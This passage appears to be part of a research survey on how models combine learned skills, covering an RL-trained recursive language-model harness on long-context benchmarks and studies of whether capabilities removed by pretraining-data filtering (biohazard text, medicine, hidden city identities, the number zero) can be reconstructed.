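Zhang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Training covered the short tasks and the skills they need but not the long tasks, so this mainly tests length generalization. For the RLM, they trained only on the main model's text, but the fresh calls use the same weights, so their behaviour may have changed too.

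They compared the RLM with the bare model, which reads the whole input in its prompt; Pi, which can use a terminal and call helper agents; and a version of the RLM that can write code but can't make fresh calls. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on the long tasks, after training on a mixture of all the short ones.

| Task | Times longer | Bare model | Pi | Code only | RLM, untrained | RLM, trained |
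|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (finding items in a long text) | 64 | .01 | .33 | .56 | .02 | .88 |
| GraphWalks (following links in a graph) | 2–8 | .08 | .12 | .84 | .30 | .98 |
| LongBench Pro (mixed questions) | 8 | .37 | .20 | .28 | .26 | .40 |
| OOLONG (comparing categories) | 8 | .32 | .20 | .00 | .32 | .60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (listing matching pairs) | 4 | .28 | .01 | .34 | .18 | .75 |
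| Ada-LEval (choosing the best answer) | 16 | .36 | .10 | .32 | .24 | .46 |

The trained RLM did best on every task, but some of these wins are weak evidence about combining skills. The MRCRv2 inputs are 2 to 4 million tokens long, and the bare model was built for about 262,000, so it failed there mostly because its context window was too small. The OOLONG-Pairs and Ada-LEval inputs fit easily within the window, which allows a fairer comparison. The RLM's lead was large on OOLONG-Pairs and small on Ada-LEval, where .10 is about five questions out of 50.

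GraphWalks can be solved mostly with ordinary code, and the code-only version scored .84. When asked which nodes point to a given node, the RLM made no fresh calls and found them with one line of text processing that works on a graph of any size. OOLONG requires fresh calls because a program can't tell which category a question belongs to, and the code-only version scored zero.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on one subject and tested them on another that needs a similar plan. The subjects changed from trivia questions to spam messages, from writing styles to the techniques needed for mathematics problems, and from opinions on Twitter to errors in chatbot transcripts. The RLM transferred best in all three cases, although the prompts included hints about each task. The RLM trained on the six short tasks also improved on the new subjects, from .36 to .56 on spam, .12 to .30 on mathematics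 and .07 to .19 on transcripts. The last two scores are still low, and dividing up the work won't help much if the fresh calls can't recognize a technique or an error.

### The gain of 26.9%

Training on short tasks helped much less on eight harder benchmarks that were structured differently from those tasks. It raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5 in the RLM harness.

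Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a more targeted method. For each benchmark, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate example data and some of the model's own attempts. Claude proposed a program for solving such tasks and built artificial tasks that the same program would solve. In some of these, prepared answers replaced fresh calls, so training took less compute. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate about 9,500 successful examples, most of which showed only the main model's part. The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5, a gain of 12.4 points (26.9% in relative terms), and needed about a third as many turns.

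RLM-27B had not seen the test documents before, but it had trained on the same kinds of task, and the training instructions often shared wording with the test questions. On the three benchmarks where no test question shared a 13-word sequence with the training instructions, RLM-27B gained 0.1, 1.7 and 4.8 points. On the other five, it gained between 9.9 and 30.6 points. Zhang and colleagues point out that this overlap does not mean answers leaked. But the pattern suggests that the model mainly learned a good program for each kind of task and became only slightly better at dividing up unfamiliar tasks.

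A harness can also lower a model's scores. Without training, the weaker Qwen3-30B model averaged 15.3 on these benchmarks as an RLM, compared with 22.6 without the harness.

The RLM also has a compositionality gap. Zhang and colleagues selected 87 tasks on which RLM-27B scored 97.5% and put them in random chains of four, where the model had to solve each task to see the next. If its errors were independent, it should have completed at least 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one session. After further training on artificial chains, it learned to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM and completed 77.5%. Telling it to do this without the training lowered the figure from 55.2% to 47.2%.

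### The model or the system

There are good reasons to credit these results to the system rather than the model alone. In the labelling example, no single call does anything new, and the Python session stores and counts the labels. Training on the same short tasks also barely helped the model on its own.

But the harness only provides storage and a way to make calls. The model has to work out how to solve the task and write the program, whereas self-ask prompts include examples of how to divide a question. The harness was the same before and after training, so the improvement came from the model's weights. The prompt advised the model to plan and delegate, but when Zhang and colleagues removed this advice, the results followed roughly the same trends on every task except MRCRv2.

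The scores on OOLONG-Pairs suggest that the credit can't be divided:

| | Before training | After training on short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | .24 | .28 |
| RLM | .18 | .75 |

Training without the harness raised the score by .04, and the harness without training lowered it by .06. Together they raised it by .51. The test has only 20 questions, but the difference is large, and it suggests that the ability depends on training a model to use this kind of harness.

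Testing a model without tools is useful to someone who plans to use it that way, but it can greatly understate what the model could do as an agent. Adding a harness for the test may not correct this. Training on tasks a quarter as long was enough to raise the score to .75, but an evaluator who saw only the first column of the table would conclude that the harness was useless.

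## Leaving material out of training and testing whether the ability returns

A developer who worries about misuse can leave a dangerous subject out of a model's training data. If this works, the model never acquires the ability, so no prompt can bring it out. But if models can combine things they learned separately, a model might rebuild the missing ability from related material that remained in the data.

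### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological hazards from pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only how they filtered the data.

The filter first searched every document for terms from a long list. About 8% of the documents in the main pretraining stage contained two or more of these terms. The simpler version of the filter discarded all of these documents. The other version passed them to a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

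To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice exam on background knowledge related to biological risks. The exam had a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model was never shown the options together, and the option it assigned the highest probability counted as its answer.

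| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final stage | Exam, options shown together | Exam, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Term list | Term list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Term list and classifier | Term list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
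| Term list and classifier | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

When the options were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, so there is no sign that they inferred the missing facts from the rest of biology. When the options were presented together, the models kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have used general tactics for multiple-choice questions, or ordinary biology may have helped them rule out some wrong answers. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge.

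The researchers then wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of scientific papers. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, suggests the small remaining difference may arise because the best answers draw on both the prompt and what a model learned in training.

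Filtering had therefore removed the facts, but the models could still use them when someone supplied them. The test of this ability was easy, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer after reading the summary. It doesn't show that the filtered models could reason about the subject like an expert.

### Stating a fact that no document states

Filtering training data can remove every sentence that explicitly states a fact but still leave clues to it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could combine such clues during training. They chose five well-known cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a meaningless name, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction from these cities to others, for example that City 50337 is 16,900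 km from Sydney.

The statements identify the city only in combination. The distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance determines which is right. To make the task harder, the researchers added random errors to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away.

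The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per city. When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, although they had to answer immediately and the prompt contained no distances. The models could also use what they had inferred to pick a food commonly eaten in the city. They gave the right food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. This question requires combining a newly learned fact with an old one, which Llama 3 8B had difficulty with.

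The models had evidently identified the cities during fine-tuning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distances into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked for an immediate answer, it essentially failed.

Results on other tasks were uneven. In one, the models saw inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14, each with a meaningless name. They could often write a correct definition of a function, but had trouble with functions that both multiplied and added. The researchers also trained the models to combine eight of the functions, then tested them on combinations of the others. This is the closest the study comes to a test of held-out combinations. The models beat the baseline only slightly, by 6% when they had to apply one function to the result of another and by 20% when they had to combine functions by adding or subtracting.

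Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. Their datasets contained thousands of clues about each hidden fact, all in similar form, whereas clues in ordinary pretraining text would be scattered among irrelevant documents. They added that the greater variety of real text might help models make these inferences. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, and today's models are much stronger than either.

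The same kind of learning can also lead a model to false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models learn to associate a fact with its implications whether or not the two are really connected. A model might therefore fill a gap in its knowledge with something false, and a user who also lacked that knowledge would have trouble noticing.

### Missing facts and missing procedures

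The kind of material left out can help predict whether an ability will return. An arbitrary fact can't be derived from unrelated ones. For example, nothing else about Hay, the invented spouse in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, implies that she was born in Showing. If a thousand birthplaces are equally likely given everything in the training data, even a perfect reasoner will be right only 0.1% of the time. But a procedure may consist of steps that a learner already knows. Someone who can multiply and subtract could work out a method of long division without ever having seen one.

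The results on hazardous biology are limited but consistent with this distinction. The exam mostly tests specific facts, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly measure whether a model could do anything dangerous. They also note that filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to comply with harmful requests, and suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge. For example, a model that has read few insults has still learned all the words it needs to write one.

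The identity of City 50337 is also a fact, but the models recovered it because the distances in the training data determined the answer. It is therefore more useful to ask how far the remaining data narrow down the missing item than whether it is a fact or a procedure. The two studies can both be right because O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed whole documents, along with most of the clues they contained, while Treutlein and colleagues deliberately supplied thousands of clues.

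Most practical abilities need facts as well as procedures, so removing enough of the facts may prevent an ability from returning even if the model could assemble the procedure. This no longer works if the user can supply the facts. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool may gain little from having a model read it.

### Filtered models tested mainly on recall

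Most other studies of filtered pretraining also test models' knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic removed potentially harmful information from pretraining data and reported a smaller effect than O'Brien and colleagues had. The score on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their filter removed medical words and phrases and left the rest of each document intact. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. One filtered model answered an open question by writing that "Bone cysts are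 a type of bacteria".

They measured the effect by comparing how much computation filtered and unfiltered models needed to predict medical text equally well. An unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest filtered model. This gap grew steadily with model size. It should have narrowed if larger models were better at reconstructing medicine from the remaining training data, so this is evidence against reconstruction, at least in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

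The experiment doesn't test composition, though. Some of the exam questions describe a patient and require reasoning as well as recall, but the models lacked the facts to reason with. Rathi and Radford themselves point out that existing tests mostly measure knowledge, and that their filter removes text *about* medicine, which may not be exactly the text that makes a model good at medicine.

They also warn that a very capable model might learn a subject from a few examples that slip through the filter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but picked up some French because some of those documents contained a few French words. Anyone who believed the data was all English might have thought GPT-2 had worked out French without seeing any. *DETER* (2026) found that filtered models with up to about a billion parameters needed very little medical text to catch up with an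 unfiltered model, so even a small leak could matter. It cautions that the results may not carry over to larger models or to dangerous subjects.

Historical models are trained without any text written after a certain date. Researchers have to train them from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, telling a modern model to answer as if it lived in an earlier time does not reliably remove its later knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models by asking about 2,344 historical events and by measuring how probable the models rate descriptions of those events. This tests only recall. A model could not work out the date of a later battle by reasoning about the world of 1913, so a correct answer suggests that modern text has leaked into the training data.

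### Tests of whether a model can work something out

Researchers can also give historical models problems that they might solve by reasoning. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on text from before 1931, which contains nothing about digital computers. They put a few short Python programs in the prompt and asked the model to write a new one. It sometimes succeeded, though far less often than a model trained on web text. In one case, reported by The Decoder, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing an addition to a subtraction.

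This comes closer to rebuilding a missing procedure than any of the exam results. The model had never seen a program in training, though it had read about arithmetic and probably about ciphers, and the prompt supplied the notation. But the solution differs from the example by only one operation, so it required little more than copying.

A more ambitious test used GPT-1900, a model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The model had to explain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, that contradict the physics of that time. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer's description of the model, reports a physics score of 0.58. But the developer had also trained the model on physics texts and then used reinforcement learning on this kind of contradiction, so the score can't show what a model would work out from the pre-1900 text alone.

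In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) left out a much simpler idea, zero as a number. They pretrained a GPT-2-sized model (124 million parameters) on text that kept number words but had no mathematical symbols, and no digits except in common dates and times. They then taught it arithmetic with 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of these used zero as a number, although the digit 0 appeared at the end of answers such as 10. The test included problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

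No model generalized to zero, with or without pretraining on language, although a person who knew that 5 − 3 is 2 and 4 − 3 is 1 might guess that 3 − 3 is one less again. Two open models with about a billion parameters also failed when the researchers replaced the familiar digits and signs with new symbols. But after the training data included 64 problems with zero, the pretrained model got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. Models without language pretraining needed about twice as many examples. The networks that Lake and Baroni had tested on SCAN also went from near-total failure to considerable success after a few dozen examples.

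When Zeng and colleagues left each of the other digits out of training in turn, the models did best on digits in the middle of the range and worst on zero and nine. They suggest that a model can fill a gap within the range of its training data more easily than it can extend beyond that range. If that holds more widely, removing one topic from the middle of a well-covered subject would be less effective than removing the whole subject. Consistent with this, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from existing studies that filtering an entire field of science gives more lasting protection than filtering a narrow topic. But Zeng and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards and answered without writing out any steps, so their failure with zero is weak evidence of what a large reasoning model could derive.

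*MathaMAGICal* (2026) compares the effects of leaving out facts and leaving out procedures, again in small models learning arithmetic. The researchers continued training partly trained models, leaving out one kind of material each time. The table shows how many of 200 test problems the models then solved, averaged over two runs.

| Material removed | Pretrained on web text | Pretrained on code |
|---|---|---|
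| A random selection | 129.5 | 160.5 |
| Basic facts | 113 | 153.5 |
| Procedures described in words | 140.5 | 170.5 |
| Worked examples | 0 | 0 |

Without worked examples, the models failed completely, even though they still had the basic facts and the descriptions in words. This suggests that missing procedures are not easy to rebuild. Removing the facts did little harm, but the comparison does not fully separate facts from procedures, because worked examples presumably contain many of the basic facts, and the models may have learned others before the deletion. Even so, having the parts and a description of how to combine them may not be enough. Similarly, training on single functions had barely helped Yuan and colleagues' model to compose them.

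The type of pretraining data also mattered. After identical training in arithmetic, with nothing removed, a model pretrained on code solved 130 problems, while one pretrained on web text solved 26. A filter that removes only text about a subject could therefore leave in material that makes the subject easier to learn.

None of these experiments removes a realistic procedure from a large model while leaving all its steps in place. *Open Technical Problems* still treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes using mathematics to investigate this safely. Researchers would make a model forget a theorem, every rewording of it and the intermediate results that lead to it. They would then ask the model to prove the theorem from basic axioms, and a proof checker would judge the result.

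The weak point of this plan is that methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often only hide it, so a successful proof might come from memory. Image generators similarly had some abilities that ordinary prompts failed to bring out. Filtering the theorem out before pretraining would be more convincing, but each new set of omissions would require training another model from scratch.
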